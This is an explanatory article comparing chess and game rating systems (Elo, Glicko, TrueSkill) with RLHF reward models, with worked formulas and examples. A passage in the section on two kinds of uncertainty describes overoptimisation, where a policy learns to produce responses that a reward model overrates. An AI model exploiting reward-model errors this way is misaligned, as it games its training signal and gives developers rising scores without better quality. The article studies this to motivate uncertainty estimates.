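# What game rating systems teach about uncertainty in learned preference scores

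## What do a chess rating and a reward model have in common?

A game rating system turns a record of who beat whom into a number for each player. The best known is the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess and the World Chess Federation adopted in 1970. A reward model is a neural network that scores a piece of text with a number. People, or other AI systems, read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and training adjusts the network until the preferred answers tend to score higher. Developers then use the scores to train language models, the programs behind chat assistants. Both ratings and reward models are based on paired comparisons, which are games or judgments where one of two items wins or the two tie.

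Elo keeps only one number per player. Later systems, such as Glicko in chess and TrueSkill in online games, also keep a measure of how far each number might be off. Most reward models still give a score without such a measure, as Elo does. Chess ratings and reward models are much alike because they use the same formula, so the newer methods may suit reward models too.

### The formula

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item $i$ a rating $\theta_i$ and sets the chance that $i$ beats $j$ at

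$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

This is the logistic function of the difference between the ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Ernst Zermelo worked the model out for chess in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect about two dozen ways of arriving at it. One of the simplest starts from odds. If Ann beats Bob at 3 to 1 and Bob beats Cat at 2 to 1, it seems reasonable that Ann should beat Cat at 6 to 1. Anyone who accepts that rule for every trio has accepted Bradley-Terry: if odds multiply along a chain then their logarithms add, and the log-odds of any pairing must be a difference between two ratings. (Rock, paper and scissors break the rule, so it is a real assumption.)

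Chess players use the same formula with different units:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}.$$

A 400-point lead therefore means odds of 10 to 1. Dividing a rating gap by $400/\ln 10$, about 173.7, converts it to natural units of log-odds. The rating rules of the International Correspondence Chess Federation, ICCF (2025), contain this step. If a player rated 1900 faces one rated 1700, the gap is $200/173.7=1.151$ natural units, and the higher-rated player's expected score is $1/(1+e^{-1.151})=1/1.316$, or about 0.76.

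The 400 in the chess rating formula is a convention. According to the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), the US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of a "class" of players, and doubling that number gave a player one class ahead an expected score of very nearly 75%.

Because a draw in chess counts as half a point, 0.76 is an expected score, and the chance of winning is lower. The formula also ignores who moves first. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* (Berg) tested it on about 2.1 million games between strong players and found that White scored 0.04 points per game more than predicted, an advantage worth about 35 rating points. Otherwise, its predictions were fairly accurate for such a crude formula.

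Louis Thurstone had proposed a Gaussian version in 1927. Each player's performance on the day varies around a true level $\mu$ in a bell curve of spread $s$, and the better performance wins:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{s_i^2+s_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) treats the two as members of one family that differ only in the curve. In practice, as Hamilton and colleagues note, the fitted models usually come out very similar. If the two curves have the same slope at zero, a 200-point lead is worth 76.0% under Bradley-Terry and 76.5% under Thurstone. The tails differ more. An underdog 800 points behind wins one game in 101 under the first formula and about one in 500 under the second.

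### Where is zero?

Suppose the chess federation added 100 points to everybody. The 1900 player would become a 2000 player, the 1700 player would become an 1800 player, and the forecast for their game would still be 0.76. No quantity of results could reveal the change, since the formula contains only differences. (The size of the unit is another matter. Doubling every rating would turn that 76% into 91%, and results would soon show it was wrong.)

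Somebody therefore has to choose the zero point. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual options, which are to make all the ratings sum to zero or to fix one item as the reference. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which rated programs that play the video game StarCraft II, set a reference opponent called "very hard" at 1000 and measured the other ratings relative to it.

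Even that is enough only if a chain of games connects all the players. Suppose the members of two chess clubs have never played each other or any common opponent. Adding 500 points to every rating in one club would not change the prediction for any game either club has played, so the results can't determine the rating gap between the clubs.

### From preferences to a trained language model

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) lists three essential steps: collecting the feedback, modeling the preferences, and training a language model against the preference model. Developers usually start with a language model already tuned on good example answers.

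In the first step, people compare responses to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe a real case in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* in which a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date, and the user preferred that answer. We can treat this comparison as a game that the second answer won.

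The second step fits the reward model. Developers commonly take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. For a comparison in which $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost, the cross-entropy loss is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}.$$

If the network scores the winner one unit above the loser, it gives the winner a probability of 0.731, and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had picked the other response, the loss would have been 1.31. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the average loss, and each comparison pushes the score gap in proportion to one minus the probability the network gave the actual winner. Elo's update uses the same difference, the result minus the expected score, and multiplies it by a constant called the K-factor.

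The third step trains the policy, which is the language model that will produce the responses. The policy $\pi$ should earn high scores without straying too far from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from those of the starting model, and the KL coefficient $\kappa$ sets the price of moving. The best possible policy has a closed form, which Liu and colleagues derive:

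$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\kappa}.$$

Because of the exponential, score differences have a very large effect on the odds when $\kappa$ is small. A one-unit advantage in score multiplies a response's odds against another response by 2.7 at $\kappa=1$ and by about 22,000 at $\kappa=0.1$.

### The same likelihood, with a network for a table

The second step can also be applied to chess players. Under Bradley-Terry, the likelihood of a season's results is the product, over all games, of $1/(1+e^{-(\theta_w-\theta_l)})$, where $\theta_w$ and $\theta_l$ are the winner's and loser's scores. The negative logarithm of this likelihood, averaged over the games, is the reward-model loss with $\theta$ in place of $r(x,y)$. Minimising that loss is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation of Bradley-Terry scores. *AlphaStar Unplugged* likewise finds a new program's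 Elo rating by minimising cross-entropy against its game results.

Chess ratings and reward model scores are produced differently. Chess has a table with one adjustable entry per player, while a reward model is a function whose last layer is typically a weighted sum of features. The table is a special case of such a sum. If each player has a feature that equals 1 for that player and 0 for everyone else, the weights are the ratings. A reward model replaces those player features with the several thousand numbers that a language model computes from a prompt and response (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA). Fang and colleagues describe RLHF as the case in which the individual term disappears altogether, because responses "lack static identities". Unlike a grandmaster's rating, which depends on the grandmaster's own games, a response's score depends on weights fitted mostly to other texts,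 so the network can score a text that nobody has compared.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human choices between clips one or two seconds long, and they compared differences in predicted reward to differences in Elo points. In Bai and colleagues' reward model, a one-unit difference in score corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

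Like chess ratings, reward model scores have no fixed zero, and the problem is worse for reward models. Annotators compare responses to one prompt at a time, so each prompt is like a chess club that never plays outsiders. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes neither the loss nor the best policy, since every response to that prompt gains equally. A score of 3.1 for a poem and 2.4 for some tax advice therefore doesn't make the poem the better answer. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by shifting their rewards to an average of zero. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) instead let raters mark every option as bad. The loss then treated the options as having lost to an imaginary response with a fixed score of 0, which acts like a reference player who plays in every club.

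### Two reasons for saying 50%

None of this yet involves uncertainty about the scores themselves. The formula's probabilities mix two kinds of doubt, though they are easy to mistake for a measure of confidence.

Suppose there are two coins. Exhaustive testing has shown that the first is fair, while the second has never been tossed and may be bent in either direction. The sensible forecast for heads is 50% for both. If each then lands heads ten times in a row, the forecast for the first coin stays at 50%, because its run was a fluke. For the second, someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should now forecast heads with probability 11/12, or about 92%.

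The belief before the tosses is the prior, and the belief after them is the posterior. Doubt about the second coin's bias is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. Doubt about the next toss of the fair coin is outcome noise, the randomness that remains even when the coin's bias is known. The second coin has both, which the 50% figure alone doesn't show.

Two chess forecasts can be identical even when one rests on much more evidence. Two veterans with hundreds of games behind them and identical ratings get a forecast of 50%, and so do two newcomers whom the federation has just entered at the same default rating. To tell these cases apart, a system has to store more than the rating. The ICCF rules also store a rating deviation (RD), the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the belief about a player's true strength. They start from a normal prior centred on the player's rating, with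 the RD as its standard deviation. Glickman (2025) points out in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* that a prior also gives a finite rating to a player who has won every game, whose maximum-likelihood rating is infinite.

The spread $s$ in Thurstone's formula describes how much a player's performance varies from day to day. It differs from $\sigma$, although both are standard deviations on the same scale. Berg works out a similar spread for the logistic model, in which a player whose rating is exactly 2500 performs between 2229 and 3049 about 95% of the time. More games would make the estimate of the player's rating more precise, but they wouldn't reduce this variation in performance.

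Human judges make occasional mistakes, as chess players do. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which keeps every predicted preference between 5% and 95% however far apart the scores are. This assumption accounts for noise in people's answers but doesn't show whether the scores are right.

In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, Glickman (2000) called Elo's treatment of all ratings as equally precise its "fundamental weakness". *RewardUQ* (2026) makes nearly the same criticism of standard reward models, which give each response a single number and neglect the epistemic uncertainty that comes from a finite set of comparisons.

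In chess, a newcomer's badly wrong rating does little harm, because it leads to a few lopsided games whose results correct it. A reward model's errors persist while a policy trains on its scores, unless someone collects new comparisons. Worse, training pushes the policy toward high-scoring responses, including those the reward model overrates.

Suppose a prompt has 100 candidate responses, all equally good, with a true score of 0. Fifty resemble the training data, and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other fifty are unusual in some way, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1.0. The errors average out to zero in both groups, so the reward model is unbiased. The best score will be around 0.2 among the familiar responses and around 2.25 among the unusual ones. A score of 2.25 corresponds to a predicted 90% chance of beating a typical response, when the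 true chance is 50%. Picking the top score will almost always pick an unusual response, and a policy trained with a small $\kappa$ will learn to produce such responses. This is one route to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Showing error bars of 0.1 and 1.0 beside the scores would reveal that the top unusual score is much less reliable than the top familiar one.

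## How does a rating record its own uncertainty?

Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman invented in the mid-1990s, puts an error bar on every rating with only a few changes to Elo's arithmetic.

### Elo's update is a gradient step

After each game, Elo changes a player's rating from $R$ to

$$R'=R+K(S-E),$$

where $S$ is the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss) and $E$ is the expected score. The opponent's rating moves equally far the other way. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, give the usual chess values of the K-factor $K$ as 32 for novices and 16 for experienced players.

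Suppose $K=32$ and the player rated 1900 meets the player rated 1700 again. The favourite's expected score is 0.76, so a win adds 32 × 0.24 = 7.7 points to the favourite's rating. A loss transfers 32 × 0.76 = 24.3 points from the favourite to the underdog.

The rule looks like a rule of thumb, but it follows from the Bradley-Terry likelihood. In natural units, let $p$ be the chance that $i$ beats $j$, the logistic function of $\theta_i-\theta_j$. The log-likelihood of a single game is

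$$\ell=S\ln p+(1-S)\ln(1-p).$$

The derivative of $p$ with respect to $\theta_i$ is $p(1-p)$, so the derivative of $\ell$ is $S(1-p)-(1-S)p$, which simplifies to $S-p$. For $\theta_j$ it is the same with the sign reversed. To make the observed result more likely, Elo's update therefore moves $\theta_i$ by $\eta(S-p)$ and $\theta_j$ by $-\eta(S-p)$, for some small step size $\eta$. One natural unit is 173.7 chess points, so $K=173.7\,\eta$, and a K-factor of 32 is a step size of 0.184.

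In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) describe Elo as online gradient descent that takes one step per game, in the order the games arrive, without revisiting earlier games. They also prove that if the step size shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ counts the games so far, Elo's average prediction loss approaches that of the best fixed ratings chosen in hindsight. This holds even if the games don't follow Bradley-Terry. But the proof relies on the shrinking step, so it doesn't cover a K-factor that stays at 32.

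### Five games or five hundred

If a player meets only equally strong opponents with correct ratings, the best-fitting rating after $n$ games has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points (the derivation of Glicko below shows why). That is 155 points after 5 games and 15.5 after 500. In both cases, Elo reports a single number, and with $K=32$ the next win against an equal opponent adds 16 points.

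Sixteen points is too little for the newcomer. Someone of true strength 1900 who starts at 1500 and plays opponents rated 1500 will gain only about 60 points in five games, so the rating still mostly reflects its starting value. The same 16 points is too much for the veteran. If the veteran's strength never changes, the rating keeps fluctuating around the true value with a standard deviation of about 53 points, however many games are played. Glickman complained in 2000 that ratings on some online chess servers failed to settle, commonly swinging enormously after a couple of hours' play.

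### The order of the games

Because Elo never revisits a game, the final ratings also depend on the order of play. Ann and Bob both start at 1500 with $K=32$ and play each other twenty times. If Ann wins the first ten games and Bob the last ten, Ann finishes at about 1435 and Bob at about 1565. If the order is reversed, the ratings swap. A Bradley-Terry fit to all twenty games gives them equal ratings.

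This makes some sense for human players, since Bob may have improved. But a language model with fixed weights doesn't improve between comparisons, and when developers rate such models from people's votes, the order of the votes is usually arbitrary.

Boubdir and colleagues measured how much the order of games affects Elo ratings. They simulated 1,000 games between two models, reshuffled the same results up to 10,000 times, and recomputed the ratings from 1400 each time. When the better model won 60% of games, the order hardly mattered. At win rates near 50%, a single ordering could rank the worse model higher, especially with a large $K$. They found the same pattern in real human judgments. Flan-t5-xxl, which had beaten a smaller model from the same family 64% to 36%, ranked higher at every K-factor. Two Dolly models that had split their comparisons 51% to 49% did not rank consistently until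 the ratings were averaged over many orders. Boubdir and colleagues recommended averaging over at least 100 orders.

Averaging over shuffles removes only the effect of game order. A model with a true win rate of 51% will lose the majority of 1,000 games about a quarter of the time, and reshuffling those games can't correct that. The standard errors from shuffling can therefore be badly misleading. In one simulation, model A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time. With $K=1$ and 100 shuffles, C was rated 19 points above B, with standard errors of about half a point, probably because the small K-factor moved the ratings too slowly to reach their proper values. With $K=16$, the models were ranked correctly.

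A cleaner remedy is to fit all the scores at once instead of updating them in sequence. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) do this by maximum likelihood in *am-ELO*, and call the method m-ELO. (The full am-ELO method also estimates how reliable each annotator is.) At the maximum the gradient is zero, which means that every model's actual total score equals its expected total. This condition doesn't depend on the order of the comparisons. Once one model's score is fixed, the log-likelihood is concave and has at most one maximum, so given enough data there is only one solution.

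The test data were 4,321 votes about 20 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The maximum-likelihood fit predicted votes about as well as Elo averaged over 1,000 shuffles of the vote order, with a mean squared error of 0.1234 against 0.1238. The two methods' rankings differed only among models of similar strength. For example, Elo ranked koala-13b above vicuna-7b, while the maximum-likelihood fit ranked vicuna-7b higher. Both models had beaten stronger models equally often, but vicuna-7b had lost fewer games to both stronger and weaker ones.

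Some recent evaluations use both Elo and Bradley-Terry. *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard for jokes written by language models, averages Elo ratings over ten shuffles of the match order and also fits a Bradley-Terry model. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) adds a Bradley-Terry fit because Elo ratings depend on match order.

Maximum likelihood still leaves the other problem, because the best-fitting score is a single number whether it comes from five games or 500. That score marks the peak of the likelihood, which gets narrower as more games are played. Glicko measures the peak's width to record how uncertain the score is.

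### Glicko's update

Like the ICCF rules, Glicko describes each player by a normal distribution centred on the rating $r$, with the RD as its standard deviation. A player rated 1500 has a 95% interval from about 814 to 2186 if the RD is 350, and from about 1402 to 1598 if the RD is 50.

The system processes games in batches called rating periods, such as a month of chess. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which applies Glicko to language models, treats each attempt at each question as a separate period. At the end of a period, Bayes' rule gives the posterior belief about each player by multiplying the prior belief by the probability of the results. But this probability depends on the opponents' true strengths, which are also uncertain.

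Glicko deals with this by averaging over what was believed about each opponent before the period. Averaging a logistic curve over a normal distribution gives something very close to another logistic curve with a gentler slope. The expected score against opponent $j$ becomes

$$E_j=\frac{1}{1+10^{-g_j(r-r_j)/400}},\qquad g_j=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+3q^2\mathrm{RD}_j^2/\pi^2}},\qquad q=\frac{\ln 10}{400}\approx 0.00576.$$

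The constants in $g_j$ come from adding variances. In natural units, the logistic distribution that represents outcome noise has variance $\pi^2/3$, and uncertainty about the opponent's strength adds $q^2\mathrm{RD}_j^2$. If we treat both as normal, the extra spread flattens the curve by a factor of $g_j$, the ratio of the old standard deviation to the new one. This factor is 1 for an opponent whose strength is known exactly, 0.988 for an RD of 50 and 0.669 for an RD of 350. A player rated 1900 therefore has an expected score of 0.68 against a 1700 opponent with an RD of 350, compared with 0.76 under Elo. This calculation is for updating one player's rating, and it uses only the opponent's RD. To forecast a game, Glickman accounts for both players' uncertainty by replacing $\mathrm{RD}_j$ in $g_j$ with $\sqrt{\mathrm{RD}_i^2+\mathrm{RD}_j^2}$. If both players have an RD of 350, the forecast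 falls to 0.65.

Next comes the evidence in the games. At the old rating $r$, the log-likelihood of the results has a slope and a curvature:

$$\text{slope}=q\sum_j g_j(S_j-E_j),\qquad \frac{1}{d^2}=q^2\sum_j g_j^2\,E_j(1-E_j).$$

The slope is Elo's gradient with the factor $g_j$ added. Statisticians call the curvature, $1/d^2$, the information in the games, and $d$ is roughly the standard error the rating would have if these games were all we knew. For $n$ games against equal opponents of known strength, $1/d^2=nq^2/4$, so $d=2/(q\sqrt{n})$, which is the $347/\sqrt{n}$ used earlier. Lopsided games contribute less information because their results are more predictable. Against an opponent 400 points weaker, $E(1-E)$ is 0.083, a third of its value in an even game.

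The last step combines the prior with the evidence. When both are normal, their precisions (one over the variance) add:

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{RD}'^2}=\frac{1}{\mathrm{RD}^2}+\frac{1}{d^2},\qquad r'=r+\mathrm{RD}'^2\,q\sum_j g_j(S_j-E_j).$$

The new rating is the old rating plus the product of the slope and the new variance. Glickman's *GLICKO-BOOST* restates these formulas from his 1999 paper and adds a term for the advantage of playing White, which I leave out here.

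### A newcomer beats an established player

A newcomer at 1500 with an RD of 350 beats an established player at 1500 with an RD of 50. For the newcomer, the opponent's discount is $g=0.988$ and the expected score is 0.5, so

$$\frac{1}{d^2}=0.0057565^2\times 0.988^2\times 0.25=8.08\times10^{-6},\qquad \frac{1}{\mathrm{RD}^2}=\frac{1}{350^2}=8.16\times10^{-6}.$$

The prior is worth almost exactly one game's evidence. The two precisions add up to $1.624\times10^{-5}$, which gives a new variance of 61,560 and a new RD of 248. The rating rises by

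$$61{,}560\times0.0057565\times0.988\times0.5=175$$

points, to 1675.

For the established player, $g=0.669$ because the newcomer's strength is so uncertain. The game adds $3.71\times10^{-6}$ to a precision of $1/50^2=4\times10^{-4}$, so the RD falls only from 50 to 49.8. The rating falls by 2,477 × 0.0057565 × 0.669 × 0.5 = 4.8 points, to about 1495.

Under Elo with $K=32$, both ratings would have moved by 16. The established player loses fewer points here mainly because that player's own RD is small. A loss to an equally established opponent would have lowered the rating by 7 points, and the newcomer's uncertainty only reduces that to 4.8. Glicko also doesn't conserve points, whereas Elo does when both players have the same K-factor.

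The formula for the new RD does not include the result $S$. If the newcomer had lost, the rating would have dropped to 1325, and the RD would still have fallen to 248. Even a very surprising result makes the RD smaller, which seems wrong if the surprise suggests that the old rating was out of date. Glickman's later systems, Glicko-2 and Glicko-boost, can increase the uncertainty in such cases.

### Elo as a special case

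Set every opponent's RD to zero. Then each $g_j$ is 1, the expected scores are Elo's, and for a single game the update becomes

$$r'=r+q\,\mathrm{RD}'^2\,(S-E).$$

This update has the same form as Elo's, with $K=q\,\mathrm{RD}'^2$, and becomes exactly Elo when $K$ is fixed for everyone. A K-factor of 32 corresponds to an RD of about 75 after every game, for beginners and grandmasters alike. Szczecinski and Tihon (2021) also treat the step size as a posterior variance in *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating*. This explains why federations lower $K$ for experienced players, whose variance has shrunk.

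In Glicko, the effective K-factor falls automatically. The table shows this for a newcomer who starts with an RD of 350 and always plays opponents who have an RD of 50 and a rating equal to the newcomer's current one. It leaves out the increase in RD that Glicko adds between periods to allow for changes in strength.

| Game | Glicko RD afterwards | Points for winning that game, Glicko | Points for winning that game, Elo with $K=32$ |
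|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 248 | 175 | 16 |
| 5 | 143 | 59 | 16 |
| 20 | 77 | 17 | 16 |
| 100 | 35 | 3.5 | 16 |
| 500 | 16 | 0.7 | 16 |

The two systems update a rating by about the same amount at around game 21. Elo adjusts it too little before then and too much afterward, at least for a player whose strength stays constant.

Glicko ratings also depend less on the order of games. Order makes no difference within a rating period and only a little between periods. If our newcomer beats one established 1500 player and loses to another in the next period, the final rating is about 1492, compared with about 1508 if the loss comes first. This gap of 17 points is small compared with the newcomer's RD, which is 210 by then. Exact Bayesian updating would leave no gap, so the gap comes from Glicko's approximations.

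### What Glicko approximates

One approximation in Glicko replaces the whole likelihood with a single slope and curvature, both taken at the old rating. This works well when the RD is small but is rather rough for the newcomer's first win. The exact posterior, computed numerically, has a mean of 1711 and a standard deviation of 279, while Glicko gives 1675 and 248. Glicko therefore raises the newcomer's rating too little and understates the uncertainty that remains after one game. The established player's exact loss is 4.3 points, close to Glicko's 4.8.

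Glicko also updates each player's rating using the opponents' ratings from before the period, without accounting for the opponents' other results during it. Glickman's *GLICKO-BOOST* partly corrects this by running the update twice, using the opponents' new ratings in the second run. In the paper's invented tournament of eight players, player F starts at 2255 with an RD of 200 and scores half a point from six games. The first run lowers F's rating to 2051. The second run starts again from 2255 and lowers it only to 2075, because F's opponents may have been stronger than their initial ratings indicated. All eight players' ratings changed less in the second run than in the first.

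The most consequential simplification is that Glicko drops the correlations between players. A game provides evidence about the difference between two strengths, so it ties the two estimates together. If Ann has just beaten Bob and we later learn that Bob is stronger than we thought, we should raise our estimate of Ann as well. Glickman (1993), in *Paired Comparison Models with Time-Varying Parameters*, kept track of this with a covariance matrix $C$, which has an entry for every pair of players. After a tournament the update is

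$$C'^{-1}=C^{-1}+R,$$

where the matrix $R$ holds the information in the results. It is the same addition of precisions as before, now for all the players jointly. Glicko keeps only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which contains each player's own variance. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) accordingly compares Glicko to a local version of the extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

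If two newcomers, each rated 1500 with an RD of 350, play each other 100 times in one rating period, win 50 games each, and play nobody else, we learn that they are about equally strong, but very little about whether both are beginners or both are masters. In the joint calculation, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 35 points, while each player's own RD is still about 248 and the correlation between the two estimates is 0.99. (However many games they play, neither RD can fall below $350/\sqrt2$, about 247.) Glicko treats each game as if it gave separate evidence about the player's level, and cuts both RDs to 51. Treating the two estimates as independent then gives the gap a standard deviation of 73. Glicko therefore greatly understates the uncertainty in each player's level and overstates the uncertainty in the difference between them.

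Ignoring covariances should do much less damage in a large, well-mixed pool of players, since most opponents have many other opponents. For the 184,920 players in the online chess data that Tang and colleagues use, a full covariance matrix would need about 17 billion covariances, while Glicko needs only 184,920 RDs. Szczecinski and Tihon add that when a system tracks correlations between players' strengths, a game changes the ratings of people who didn't play in it, which players may find odd.

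That sort of change is normal for a reward model. All its scores come from the same weights, so a comparison between two responses also changes the scores of others, and the errors in those scores are correlated. A separate RD for each response could not record these correlations.

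## How does TrueSkill rate teams, draws and many players at once?

Glicko only handles games between two players. Xbox Live, Microsoft's online gaming service, also had team games and eight-player free-for-all matches, and it needed a rating for each person to set up even matches. Microsoft's researchers built TrueSkill for this, and Herbrich, Minka and Graepel described it in *TrueSkill* (2006). It stores a mean $\mu$ and a rating deviation $\sigma$ for every player, as Glicko does, but it starts from a layered model of how skills lead to a match result, then works backward from the result to the skills.

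### From skills to a result

Each player $i$ has a skill $s_i$, and the belief about that skill is a normal distribution. In a match, the player's performance $p_i$ varies around $s_i$ with standard deviation $\beta$, which is the outcome noise and is the same for everyone. A team's performance $T$ is the sum of its members' performances:

$$s_i\sim N(\mu_i,\sigma_i^2),\qquad p_i\sim N(s_i,\beta^2),\qquad T=\sum_{i\in\text{team}}p_i.$$

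The model then puts the teams in finishing order and takes the difference between each team and the next one down. The higher team wins if it is ahead by more than a draw margin $\varepsilon$, and the two draw if the gap is $\varepsilon$ or less. In Herbrich and colleagues' example, player 1 alone beats the pair of players 2 and 3, who draw with player 4. The result therefore means that

$$p_1-(p_2+p_3)>\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad |(p_2+p_3)-p_4|\le\varepsilon.$$

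On Xbox Live, a newcomer started with $\mu=25$ and $\sigma=25/3\approx8.33$, and $\beta$ was $25/6\approx4.17$. If both players' skills were known exactly, a gap of $\beta$ would give the stronger one a 76% chance of winning, the same as a 200-point lead in chess. A newcomer's $\sigma$ is therefore worth about 400 chess points, slightly more than Glicko's 350. (TrueSkill also widens every $\sigma$ a little between matches, in case skills have changed. The calculations below leave this out.)

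### Passing messages

Updating the skills with Bayes' rule means averaging over all the performances that could have produced the result. This is a large calculation with eight players, so TrueSkill breaks it up using a factor graph, a diagram with a circle for each unknown quantity and a square for each rule connecting them, such as "this team's performance is the sum of its two players' performances". Each rule involves only a few quantities, so the calculation at each square is small. Each calculation produces a message, a curve showing how well each possible value of one quantity fits the evidence from that part of the graph. Multiplying the messages that arrive at a circle gives the belief about that quantity.

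In *A solution*, Winn works through a game between Jill, whose skill is believed to be 120 with a $\sigma$ of 40, and Fred, at 100 with a $\sigma$ of 5. The example uses a different scale from Xbox Live's, with $\beta=5$. Jill wins. The message from that result to Jill's performance is an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for performances far below Fred's and levels off for performances far above his, because those would all explain the win equally well.

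Until then, every curve in the calculation is a normal distribution, which takes only two numbers to store. The exact belief about Jill's skill after the win takes four, and the count would keep growing with every game. TrueSkill has to get back to a normal distribution, but it can't simply use the one with the same mean and variance as the S-shaped curve, because that curve never comes back down and so has no finite mean or variance.

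Expectation propagation, which Tom Minka published in 2001, solves this in three steps. First, it multiplies the S-shaped curve by the belief about Jill's performance from the rest of the graph, which produces a hump. Then it replaces the hump with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance. Finally, it divides by the belief from the first step, which would otherwise be counted twice. That leaves a normal message with a mean of 160.8 and a standard deviation of 40.2. Allowing for outcome noise and combining this message with the prior gives Jill a rating of 140.1 with a $\sigma$ of 28.5.

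For one game between two players, TrueSkill's means and standard deviations are exact, whereas Glicko put its winning newcomer 36 points below the exact mean. But TrueSkill's normal curve leaves out the skew of the true posterior, and TrueSkill, like Glicko, ignores the correlation that a game creates between the two players' skills.

### The two-player update

For two players, all this message passing reduces to a few formulas. Suppose $a$ beats $b$, and let

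$$c^2=2\beta^2+\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2,\qquad t=\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b-\varepsilon}{c}.$$

Before the match, $c$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two performances. The update uses two correction functions,

$$v(t)=\frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)},\qquad w(t)=v(t)\,\bigl(v(t)+t\bigr),$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the area to its left. Knowing that $a$ won raises the expected performance difference by $c\,v(t)$ and removes a fraction $w(t)$ of its variance. Each player's skill then takes a share of that change:

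$$\mu_a'=\mu_a+\frac{\sigma_a^2}{c}v(t),\qquad \mu_b'=\mu_b-\frac{\sigma_b^2}{c}v(t),\qquad \sigma_i'^2=\sigma_i^2\left(1-\frac{\sigma_i^2}{c^2}w(t)\right).$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the winner's formulas, without the draw margin, as a way of rating AI models.

Take two new players and a game that can't end in a draw. Each has $\sigma^2=69.4$, and $2\beta^2=34.7$, so $c^2=173.6$ and $c=13.18$. Their means are equal, so $t=0$, $v=0.399/0.5=0.798$ and $w=0.798^2=0.637$. The means move by

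$$\frac{69.4}{13.18}\times0.798=4.2,$$

which takes the winner to 29.2 and the loser to 20.8. The variance of each falls to $69.4\times(1-0.4\times0.637)=51.8$, so both $\sigma$s drop to 7.2.

When two players have different $\sigma$s, their ratings change by different amounts. Jill gained 20 points by beating Fred, but under the formula Fred loses only 0.3 because his skill was already well known.

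The result also affects how far $\sigma$ falls, which it doesn't in Glicko. Suppose the two players still have a $\sigma$ of 8.33 each, but one is rated 30 and the other 20. If the favourite wins, both ratings move by 2.0 points and the $\sigma$s fall to 7.56. If the underdog wins, the ratings move by 7.0 points and the $\sigma$s fall to 6.93. The upset reduces the uncertainty more because, under a normal distribution, an unlikely win was probably a narrow one, which leaves a fairly small range of likely performance differences. If an upset should make us doubt the old ratings, this rule is even harder to justify than Glicko's.

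### What a draw adds

Herbrich and colleagues set the draw margin from the share $D$ of games that end in draws. For teams of $n_1$ and $n_2$ players,

$$D=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta\sqrt{n_1+n_2}}\right)-1.$$

If 10% of two-player games are draws, $\varepsilon$ is 0.74 on the Xbox scale. After a win, the update keeps the part of the bell curve above $\varepsilon$. After a draw, it keeps only the slice between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and the correction functions become, with $m=(\mu_a-\mu_b)/c$ and $e=\varepsilon/c$,

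$$v=\frac{\phi(e+m)-\phi(e-m)}{\Phi(e-m)-\Phi(-e-m)},\qquad w=v^2+\frac{(e-m)\phi(e-m)+(e+m)\phi(e+m)}{\Phi(e-m)-\Phi(-e-m)}.$$

Here a positive change in the performance difference raises $a$'s rating and lowers $b$'s, as before. If our two newcomers draw, both ratings stay at 25, but their $\sigma$s fall to 6.46, compared with about 7.2 after a win. The draw reduces uncertainty more because it means the two performances were nearly equal, while a win leaves open how far apart they were. In Glicko, a draw reduces the RD by the same amount as a win.

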